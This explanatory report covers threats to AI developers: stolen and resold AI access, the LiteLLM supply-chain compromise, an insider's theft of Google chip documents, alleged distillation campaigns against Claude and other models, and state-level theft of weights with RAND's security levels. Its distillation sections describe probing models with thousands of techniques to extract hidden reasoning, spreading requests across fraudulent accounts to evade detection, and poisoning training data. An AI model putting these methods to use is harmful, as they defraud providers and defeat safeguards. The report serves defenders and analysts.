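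Criminals look for open AI servers, although an open server is not proof of a crime. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* documents a campaign that found exposed AI servers, checked what they could do and resold access to them. Sysdig identifies the reseller as silver.inc, which advertised on the chat services Telegram and Discord. In June 2026 Sysdig also reported that attackers were using somebody's open Ollama server to run an automated attack tool. The attackers were still testing the tool, and Sysdig had not seen them use it against anyone else.

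### Whether these attackers matter

An AI developer has some reason to worry less about opportunists than about states. A customer's key only lets the holder send requests, and Ollama servers mostly run models that anyone can download. None of the thieves in these cases obtained the weights of a leading commercial model. But their attempts are easy to repeat, so even a low success rate gives them a steady supply of accounts, and some of that access is useful to more capable attackers.

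There is good evidence that criminals sell stolen AI credentials to one another. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a group, UNC6780, that collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminal groups. Google also found a server set up to sort and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. UNC6780 is skilled enough to have planted malicious code in widely used open-source packages, so its sales confirm that buyers exist but not how much of the supply comes from amateurs. It is plausible that amateurs contribute, because the infostealer data that Okta examined was free.

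The evidence that states buy this kind of access is weaker. Techzine reports that UNC6508, a group linked to China, runs models on other organisations' hijacked computers, where no AI provider can monitor what it does. Avoiding monitoring gives states a motive to buy such access, but the report does not establish that UNC6508 bought any.

Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, warns that attacks made through stolen AI accounts are also much harder to trace to their source. The victim may lose more than money, because cloud credentials often give access to other things besides AI models. In one of Mandiant's cases, the intruder searched the company's databases for administrator passwords.

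It is uncertain how common any of this is. Mandiant investigates for organisations that call it in, so its cases probably favour large losses over small ones. CrowdStrike reports that gaining access to models made up 16 per cent of the AI-related attack techniques it observed in a year, but that figure does not show how many companies were attacked. Collier said that Google saw only a few LLMjacking incidents at the start of 2026 and a whole ecosystem by November, but some of that growth may come from investigators knowing what to look for. In ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*, an engineer at the security firm ESET calls South African banks and telecoms companies primary targets but concedes that data from the country are limited. The Ollama scan does not depend on any company's customer list, and other researchers could repeat it, but it counts open servers rather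 than thefts.

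## Organised criminal groups and insiders

Opportunists depend on someone leaving access exposed, but an attacker at OC3, the next level on RAND's scale, can succeed against a target that has taken reasonable care. A criminal group at this level can divide the work among people with different skills, wait months for an opening, and buy tools or access its members cannot produce. An insider may need none of this, because the employer has already provided a login and a reason to open the files.

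### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use many companies' AI models through one interface. In March 2026, attackers published two versions of it containing code that stole passwords and keys. They reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a free program that developers use to scan their software for vulnerabilities.

Aqua Security (2026), the company behind Trivy, traces the attack to late February. Intruders exploited a misconfiguration in the automated system that builds and publishes Trivy, and obtained a token with high-level permissions. Trivy's team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, which the intruders kept using. On 19 March, the intruders published a malicious version of Trivy.

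LiteLLM's build system used the scanner Trivy to check each release. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's two leaders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame three weaknesses for the attack that followed. The build system did not pin Trivy to a version that somebody had already checked, so it accepted whatever version was current. All the build steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read credentials that only the publishing step needed. Those credentials were also permanent, so they still worked when the attackers used them.

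The attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers install packages. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and the second 13 minutes later. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code searched a computer for secrets such as cloud credentials and database passwords, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own.

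The security company Integrity360 reports that a mistake in the second version made it keep starting copies of itself until it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, whose researchers then found the malicious code. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how hundreds of bots then flooded the public warning thread to bury the discussion.

LiteLLM estimates that the packages were available for about 40 minutes. They were probably available for longer, because FutureSearch was the first to alert PyPI and, according to Integrity360's timeline, found the code 69 minutes after the first release.

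The table estimates what each step required. The estimates are a judgement based on these accounts.

| Step | Skill or purchase | Defence that could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a token from Trivy's build system | Specialist knowledge of how software projects publish releases | Correct configuration, and a token with fewer permissions |
| Keeping access after Trivy changed its credentials | Patience | Replacing every credential together |
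| Writing the malicious code | Good programming, despite the mistake in the second LiteLLM version | Installing only versions that somebody has already checked |
| Registering a look-alike web address | A small fee | Blocking outgoing connections to unfamiliar addresses |
| Publishing LiteLLM with stolen credentials | Almost none | Credentials that expire soon after each release |
| Flooding the warning thread | A network of bots, which criminals can rent | A private channel for reporting malware |

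The first step required the rarest skill, and even that step exploited a misconfiguration rather than a zero-day. Each theft made the next easier. By the time the attackers reached LiteLLM, they could publish under its name without breaking into anything else.

SC Media and other outlets link the attack to a group called TeamPCP, whose headcount and budget are unknown. One capable person could perhaps have carried out the LiteLLM part in a few weeks, which would be OC2. But Integrity360 reports that in the days before the LiteLLM attack, the same attackers released a self-spreading program among JavaScript packages and compromised a tool from the security company Checkmarx. That much work in one week suggests a team, which would be OC3.

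Anyone running the company's official ready-made image of LiteLLM was safe, because the image fixes the versions of the packages it depends on, which is a routine precaution. Programmers who installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version could get the malicious one, and so could people who used another program that installs LiteLLM automatically.

Dholakia and Jaff now plan to wait before adopting new versions of third-party packages. A three-day delay would have protected LiteLLM's users, since PyPI had removed both versions by the afternoon. But it would also leave known flaws unpatched for three more days, and the first LLMjacking victims that Sysdig described had been too slow to update. To avoid both problems, a company needs someone who can tell an urgent security fix from an ordinary release. Dholakia and Jaff's post advertises for two engineers, one to secure the build system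 and one to secure the application.

### Data theft from an AI supplier

One of the victims was Mercor, a start-up that hires specialists such as doctors and lawyers to help produce training data. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A thief who gets into such a supplier may learn what several competing developers are trying to teach their models without attacking the developers themselves.

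The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks on the internet, identifies Mercor as the first organisation to confirm it was a victim of TeamPCP's campaign. Lapsus$, an extortion group separate from TeamPCP, said it had taken about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Extortion groups typically threaten to publish stolen data unless the victim pays, and release a sample to prove they have it. SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reports that Lapsus$ released a sample that appeared to include internal messages.

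Lapsus$ may have got the data by buying access from TeamPCP, working with it, or breaking in separately. A sale would resemble UNC6780's trade in stolen credentials. Selling access lets a group that is good at planting code make money without negotiating with victims, which it may have no interest in doing. The buyer can then extort those victims even though it may not be able to compromise a software package itself.

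The harm to AI developers is also uncertain. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) suggests the breach exposed the methods behind leading models, but Fortune attributes similar claims to unconfirmed reports. The commercial damage is clearer. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and Mercor faced a class action covering more than 40,000 people.

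Mercor said it was one of thousands of affected companies, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. That is plausible for a package as popular as LiteLLM, but Mercor had an interest in presenting itself as one victim among many.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that companies use to train AI models, and his job gave him access to confidential documents about Google's AI data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied the contents of such documents into the notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Google logged certain transfers out of its network, but prosecutors said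 this method helped him avoid immediate detection.

The documents described Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. They could help a competitor build the computers that train models, though they did not include model weights. The indictment lists more than 1,000 files, while Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors cited more than 500 at the trial.

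Less than a month after the first upload, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, without telling Google about it or the Rongshu offer.

Google did not notice any of Ding's uploads until December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. On 8 December he told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. He did not mention the earlier uploads. On 29 December Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, just over 19 months after the first. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

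Google's investigators also found footage of another employee scanning Ding's badge at the entrance to his building on three days when Ding was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this so that he would seem to be at work.

Google did not search his older activity until three weeks after the interview. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology*, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which means after he had signed the statement. Google already had the records of his older activity, and if it had searched them on 8 December, it might have secured the files before he made another copy.

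In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government or knowledge that the theft would do so. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions in August because the evidence of either was insufficient. The theft convictions stood. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*

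Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal, and that the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other companies in October. One of those four, the start-up programme MiraclePlus, denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

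It is also unclear what the theft achieved. Ding circulated a Zhisuan document that described the need to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that his lawyer told the jury he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. Google still lost control of the documents, but there is no public evidence that anyone built a working copy of its platform.

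Punishment may not deter the next employee much. The restitution is roughly 13 months of the salary Rongshu offered, before any bonus or shares. Sentences also vary widely. The Justice Department obtained an 18-month sentence for Anthony Levandowski, who took secrets from Google's self-driving car programme as he left. In November 2025 another engineer, Gong Chenguang, received 46 months for stealing missile-detection secrets, according to California Insider, though his case did not involve AI models.

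### Why access can replace skill

In his August ruling, Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing twelve days later, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort". Either way, Ding took chip designs from Google by copying text into a notes application, which requires no hacking skill.

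TeamPCP spent about four weeks getting from Trivy to the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Google, Ding's employer, gave him access and a laptop that its network already trusted. An insider also knows which documents matter and what colleagues consider normal, and can ask one of them for a favour.

This helps explain why specialists worry about insiders whatever the level of the attacker. Participants in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated attacks that exploit weaknesses in personnel and procedures as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. These ratings are expert opinions rather than counts of incidents, but Ding's case is consistent with them.

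Besides stealing, an insider on the right team could add poisoned data to a training set directly, without relying on the developer to collect it. The same insider might be able to delete the evidence, which is one reason Banerjee and Aarne recommend logs that nobody can alter.

### What insider controls cost

Background checks are most useful against people who take a job in order to steal from the employer. An applicant using a false identity has to invent a work history, which a call to a previous employer may expose. Checks at hiring would probably not have stopped Ding, who had worked for several other technology companies in the United States and spent three years at Google before the first upload.

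Repeating the checks during employment might reveal a second job or sudden debts, but it means asking staff about their money, travel and relationships. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reserve vetting to government standards for the top two of their five levels, which also include limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect such measures to change how a company works, and some may be impossible without government help. Researchers who dislike the restrictions can move to a competitor that has none.

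Vetting can also be unfair. Law360's *USA v. Ding* records that in April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a country other than China. Employees may suspect a company's security department of the same bias. If a company watches its Chinese staff more closely than everyone else, it gives honest people a reason to leave and overlooks other employees who want to take files to a competitor.

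Dividing information into compartments limits what each person can access, whatever their motives. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this the central principle for protecting algorithmic insights, with stricter divisions at each level from the second upwards. Google already restricted the stolen material to employees whose work related to it, but that group was broad enough that an engineer who worked on GPU software could collect the designs of a different kind of chip. Narrower compartments would probably have reduced what he could take.

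They would also have made it harder for honest engineers to learn from one another. An engineer improving the software for one chip may get a useful idea from the design of another, but won't know to ask for a document they have never heard of. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this conflict to be sharper for insights than for weights, because a company can lock weights in one place without much effect on most people's work.

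Monitoring records what people do without restricting their work. Google logged employees' file transfers, login addresses and badge scans, which software and analysts checked for suspicious patterns. One alert compared where an employee had scanned a badge with where their account had logged in from.

Most alerts of this kind will concern honest people, because thieves are rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, two of whom are stealing documents. Each year, its monitoring has a 90 per cent chance of flagging each thief and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other employees. On average it will flag 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 thieves and 0.01 × 4,998 ≈ 50 honest employees, so about one flagged person in 29 is a thief. If investigators treat all of them as suspects, the company loses a good deal of its employees' trust for each thief it catches. If there are too few analysts, they may accept a plausible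 explanation and close the case, as Google's investigator seems to have done with Ding on 8 December.

One compromise is to keep the records but search an employee's older activity only after a specific event, such as a confirmed upload to a private account or a resignation. This intrudes on far fewer people than constant review, and it could have uncovered Ding's earlier uploads three weeks sooner. It would not stop an employee who remembers how a technique works from explaining it to their next employer.

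## Companies that copy models through paid access

A company with enough money and machine-learning staff can copy some of a competitor's technology by paying to use the competitor's model and training its own on the answers. This doesn't require an insider like Linwei Ding, who took documents from Google while working there.

The US government and several US AI companies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale. China's government rejects the accusation. Almost all the public information about these distillation campaigns comes from the accusers.

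### How a campaign works

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so a Chinese developer must first hide its identity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes intermediaries known as transfer stations, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. To the provider, the accounts seem to belong to unconnected people in places such as Singapore or Japan. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic found one network running tens of thousands of accounts at once. Some transfer stations also use stolen keys, so the criminals who resell cheap access to individuals may be supplying large companies too.

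The developer also has to decide what to ask. If its own model writes poor database code, its staff might have a program send 200,000 database problems to the stronger model and save every solution. The most useful material is often the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before it answers, because it contains the method as well as the result. Providers often hide or shorten this working, but companies that copy models try to get it anyway. Anthropic says that one company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

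A company copying a model can use its own customers' questions without their knowledge. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek did much the same to some of its customers. It accuses the electronics company Xiaomi of saving customers' conversations with Xiaomi's own models and running them through Claude later. Real conversations are a better guide to what customers want than invented questions, but they also contain secrets. An engineer at a Chinese state-owned company who thought they were using Kimi sent Claude working credentials from several major companies.

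The developer then filters what it has collected. Even a strong model makes mistakes, repeats itself and refuses some requests, and training on those answers would make the copy worse. A program can run the collected code to see whether it works, and another model can grade answers that have no simple test. Anthropic says that Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, used Claude to clean up the reasoning it had taken from Claude.

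The last step is training, usually by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a question *x* and a collected answer made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces the loss

*L* = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the copier's model gives each token of the answer, based on the question and the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token that the model considered 20 per cent likely adds 1.61 to the loss, and one that it considered 80 per cent likely adds only 0.22. Over millions of answers, the copier's model becomes more likely to write what the original would have written. The calculation uses only the text of the answers, so the copier doesn't need the original's weights.

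### The skills involved

A distillation campaign needs people who can tell what their own model lacks, write questions that draw it out of the model being copied, recognise bad answers and train on the good ones without damaging what their model already does well. These skills differ from those of an intruder, who has to find a flaw or a password, move through a network without setting off alarms and get the files out.

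Campaigns also need engineers to keep requests going through. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes central systems that choose among accounts, providers and models by price and availability, and remove identifying information from the requests they route. A company that already runs a large online service will have people who can build this. It can pay a transfer station for the remaining skill, which is creating false identities.

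Getting a model to reveal its hidden reasoning is the part of copying closest to hacking, because it involves testing a defence until an attempt succeeds. Even then, the company doing the copying targets the model's behaviour rather than a server.

The speed of these companies is one sign that they are well organised. According to SecureWorld, US agencies claim that the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* quotes the agencies as saying the campaigns involved "significant organizational investment".

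### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling U.S. companies' AI models. According to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies say distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

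The agencies also say the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that the government ordered or paid for the copying. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present this awareness as an inference and offer no direct evidence of state direction. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* summarises their position as saying that Beijing tacitly encouraged the companies but did not direct them. If that is right, the companies cannot count on an intelligence agency's hackers or intercepted messages, although the government may shield them from foreign courts.

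Some details in the agencies' lists of copied models don't fit the accusations. The agencies list twelve models that they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out, so DeepSeek could only have used it for a later version. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot didn't need a false account to use it. These problems don't disprove the main accusation, but they are a reason to be careful with the lists.

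### Anthropic's figures

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published counts for five companies. The daily averages in the table are simple division.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
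| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are hard to compare because the periods differ. DeepSeek's total is about a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was more than half of Alibaba's. Anthropic also accuses MiniMax of setting up a transfer station through a shell company, and the Chinese AI company SenseTime of buying saved conversations. StepFun appears only in the agencies' advisory, which names six companies but not Xiaomi or SenseTime.

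Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges in a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic "described as fraudulent" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). The whole campaign made 151 million exchanges, fewer than 43,000 per account on average, because it used more accounts than the 3,500 behind the peak. One pool that Anthropic banned contained nearly 5,000. On the busiest day, each account sent about 860 requests on average, or one every 100 seconds, which a programmer could match by leaving an agent running.

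Anthropic had given lower figures in June. Eastland reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* that Anthropic told US officials about 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* dates these exchanges from 22 April to 5 June, an average of about 640,000 a day. Either Alibaba's use rose sharply after that or Anthropic later traced more of the traffic to Alibaba.

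Copying is difficult to trace to a particular company because transfer stations serve several customers. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions, but outsiders cannot check them without its private records. Some exchanges also serve purposes other than copying answers. In one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its 3 million exchanges to clean material it already had.

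Other known campaigns are much smaller. Just Security reports that in February, Anthropic attributed just over 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined. Lawfare mentions a Google case with 100,000 queries. Google also lists researchers among those trying to clone its models' logic, so Chinese companies are not the only ones interested.

### Whether this is an attack

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba had no comment in June. After the advisory, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appears in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Their silence doesn't show whether the accusations are true, since a company facing possible sanctions may prefer to let its government answer.

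China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said that companies around the world use distillation, and accused the United States of double standards. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry also said the claims had no legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

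The strength of the legal objection depends on how the copier got the answers. Suppose three companies train on the same million answers. One bought them under its own name after accepting terms that forbid this use, so it broke a contract. Another used stolen keys, which also took money from the keys' owners. A third bought saved conversations from a reseller and may never have agreed to the provider's terms. Someone who sees this as only a contract dispute could argue that the provider still has its model and was paid for its answers, at least by the first company. The provider would reply that the copier is benefiting from years of research that the provider paid for.

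A company that knowingly uses accounts opened with stolen cards is taking part in a fraud, no matter who owns the model's answers and even if training on them turns out to be lawful. "Attack" is a reasonable word for that, and for deliberately getting around a model's protections. It fits less well when a customer registers openly, pays the full price and breaks one clause of the terms.

The charge of double standards has some merit, but it has no bearing on whether the Chinese companies did what the agencies say they did. Fortune notes that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded about 500,000 books from pirate libraries to train its models. Other US developers face lawsuits over their training data.

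Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it competes with these companies. It has asked the US government to do more against them. Eastland reports that two senators planned an amendment to blacklist or sanction Chinese firms that improperly use US models' output to train competitors. Yet the accusation may hurt Anthropic with investors, because it implies that a rival can copy part of its product through ordinary accounts. Fortune (2026) linked the Alibaba dispute to Anthropic's planned stock market listing and the question of whether it can defend its lead.

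Some of Anthropic's critics have interests too. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng calls the June accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused less than three months later.

### How much ability comes from copying

The best evidence would be a comparison of two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the collected answers. The accused companies could make this comparison, but outsiders don't have the data. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it published no figures. Even if the result is right, a company that already had a strong model might gain less.

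The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is good evidence that the companies expected to benefit, but it does not measure how much they did. Just Security concludes that Chinese efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", though engineering could still account for much of them. China's Foreign Ministry credits self-reliance.

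The agencies also dispute the $5.6 million training cost that DeepSeek's technical report gives for V3. They call it misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation, but SecureWorld points out that they offer no independent estimate of that cost.

Copying alone may narrow a lead without reversing it. On the day of the advisory, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese developers "can never get ahead of us" because they distil US models. He would probably be right if they only imitated those models, but developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training rewards the attempts that work. A model trained this way can go beyond the examples it started from.

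### Detecting campaigns without harming honest customers

Most of the signs the agencies suggest watching for also have innocent explanations. The signs in the table come from Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, and the examples of honest customers are invented.

| Sign of a campaign | Honest customer who might show it |
|---|---|
| Use around the clock, with no idle periods | A company whose agent checks documents overnight |
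| A new subscription that reaches its limit almost at once | A start-up moving a finished product from another provider |
| One subscription with as much traffic as a whole company | A researcher testing a model on thousands of questions |
| Similar behaviour across many accounts | A university class doing the same exercise |
| Sudden changes in identifying data | An employee who travels and works from hotels |

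Security Affairs notes that any one sign might mean nothing, so the agencies rely on combinations of signs. How well this works depends on whether the signs occur independently. Suppose a provider has 2 million honest accounts and each of three signs appears in 5 per cent of them. If the signs are independent, all three appear in 250 accounts (0.05³ of 2 million). But one overnight job can cause heavy use, constant use and rapid growth together. If half the accounts with the first sign also have the other two, the provider will wrongly suspect 50,000 customers.

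A careful campaign can also keep the number of requests from each account low. Anthropic says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. No sensible per-account limit would catch that. Anthropic therefore looks for links between accounts and tries to trace them to one organisation before acting. This catches more, but the provider has to examine a lot of customer data. Anthropic's published report includes details from the conversations of people who did not know they were using Claude.

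Providers can ask the holder of a suspicious account for proof of identity, as Anthropic sometimes does. An honest customer loses some time and privacy but knows what has happened and can fix the problem. A transfer station may pass the check with a stolen identity or abandon the account. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

The agencies also recommend quietly giving suspected copiers worse answers, for example by limiting the depth of the reasoning or switching them to a weaker model. They advise providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but providers first have to recognise who those people are. SecureWorld warns that honest high-volume customers may now wonder whether their own answers have been made worse. These customers may also be less likely than the copiers to notice the change, because the agencies say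 copying campaigns have systems for detecting such countermeasures, and an engineering firm that has paid for a model's best reasoning probably doesn't.

Other protections apply to everyone. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes the text less useful for training but also gives honest developers less information when an answer is wrong. The agencies suggest differential privacy, which here means adding controlled noise to a model's output, and acknowledge that stronger protection can make the model less accurate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants to avoid discouraging authorised distillation, which uses the same technique as the copying companies but with the provider's permission. Protections can also fail. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) covers a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning between models.

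Sharing information would help providers notice a campaign that spreads its requests among them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share some information, and the agencies want cloud companies and resellers to join. SecureWorld notes that the agencies do not say who would organise this or what legal protection participants would have. Sharing would also make mistakes more serious, because if one company wrongly suspects a customer, that customer could lose access to several.

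Protecting one model may lead a company to copy another. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up trying to copy the cyber skills of Anthropic's Fable model because of the safeguards, then turned to an older Claude model and a US competitor's model. Some copying also leaves no suspicious account to find. SenseTime, for example, bought saved conversations in which other people had made the requests for their own use.

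## State operations and the security needed to stop them

Someone who pays for a model's answers can only make an imperfect copy from them. A government that wants the original can try to steal the weights, using a range of methods that few criminal gangs or competitors could combine. On RAND's scale, OC4 covers the standard operations of leading cyber-capable states, and OC5 covers their few highest-priority operations.

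### What a state can add to an attack

Criminals sometimes have a zero-day, but a state can keep a stock of them. Reaching the weights may take several, such as one to take over an engineer's browser, another to get out of the browser's protected area and a third to enter the server. If a vendor fixes one during the operation, a state can switch to another, while a gang might have to give up. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, used four zero-days in Windows and damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Defenders can reduce the risk by removing unnecessary software from the machines that hold the weights, which leaves fewer flaws to find.

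States can also intercept communications on a large scale. Encryption hides the content, but perhaps not for ever. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted information in the hope of reading it later, Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. If a company sends encrypted weights between two data centres today and a state breaks the encryption in eight years, the model will probably be obsolete, but an engineer's private messages from today might still be useful for blackmail.

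Intelligence services also recruit insiders. An officer can spend a year befriending an engineer, pay off the engineer's debts or threaten relatives who live in the officer's country. The service can then provide things most insiders lack, such as a safe way to hand over stolen files.

Physical entry gets around many network defences. An intruder can enter an office with the cleaners and attach a small device that records what an employee types, or tamper with a laptop left in a hotel room. Companies can give travelling staff laptops with nothing important on them.

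Attackers may tamper with hardware before the customer receives it. NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published by journalists in 2014 described staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, adding surveillance devices and sending the equipment on to the buyers. A security scan may miss such tampering because it lies beneath the software being scanned. Buyers can track shipments, use several suppliers and take apart a random sample of what arrives.

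A state gives its own hackers legal cover and can order companies under its authority to help them. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. An AI developer therefore has to consider which governments could give orders to its suppliers, even if it trusts the suppliers.

An OC5 operation can combine all of these methods for years. Stuxnet probably reached its target, which had no direct internet connection, on a USB drive. A company that isolates its weights in the same way still has to control every person and device that enters the room where they are stored.

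### How much is known about the scale

RAND's evidence on how often states run such operations is old and indirect. The count of 231 operations in 2011, from a leaked budget document, covers only the United States and does not show how many resembled the theft of a model. The US Defense Department's 2020 budget figure of $3.7 billion includes defensive work and leaves out civilian intelligence agencies. RAND's figure of more than 100 OC4 operations a year is an expert judgement from 2024, which is consistent with the 2011 count but does not confirm it.

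The public evidence about methods is similarly weak, and it is thinnest for the attackers who are hardest to stop. RAND's 2024 study lists attack vectors for stealing model weights, and RAND looked for a real-world example of each one before including it. For a few advanced methods, it had no example it could publish and relied on several experts who said states had used them. Only six of its 32 interviewees were government national security staff, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors.

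### The five security levels

The table gives typical measures for each of RAND's security levels rather than a complete list.

| Level | What the system should do | Typical measures for protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stop amateur attempts | Prompt software updates; a second login step; basic limits on who can open files |
| SL2 | Likely stop most professional opportunistic efforts | Weights kept on servers and off laptops; encryption when they move; regular testing by invited attackers |
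| SL3 | Likely stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Few copies, all in monitored stores; interfaces that let staff use the weights without copying them; a programme to detect insiders |
| SL4 | Likely stop most standard operations by leading states | Isolated storage; chips that keep the weights encrypted in memory while the model runs; close inspection of hardware and suppliers |
| SL5 | Plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Physical limits on how fast data can leave; purpose-built hardware around the weights; completely isolated networks for research |

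Each security measure belongs at the lowest level whose attackers can use the method it blocks. Amateurs can try stolen passwords, so a second login step belongs at SL1. Picking up the faint radio signals that computers give off takes specialist equipment and people close to the building, so shielding against it belongs near the top. If cheap equipment later let gangs use the same technique, the shielding would have to move down to SL3.

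The levels are cumulative, so a company can spend a great deal on a few impressive protections without rising a level. A company with a shielded room but no second login step would fail SL1, because an amateur who had a password could log in.

SL3 now has the most detailed public instructions of any security level. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls, adapted from a NIST catalogue, against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects that a company could introduce the controls in stages within six to twelve months. A developer that began when the document appeared in August 2026 would finish between February and August 2027.

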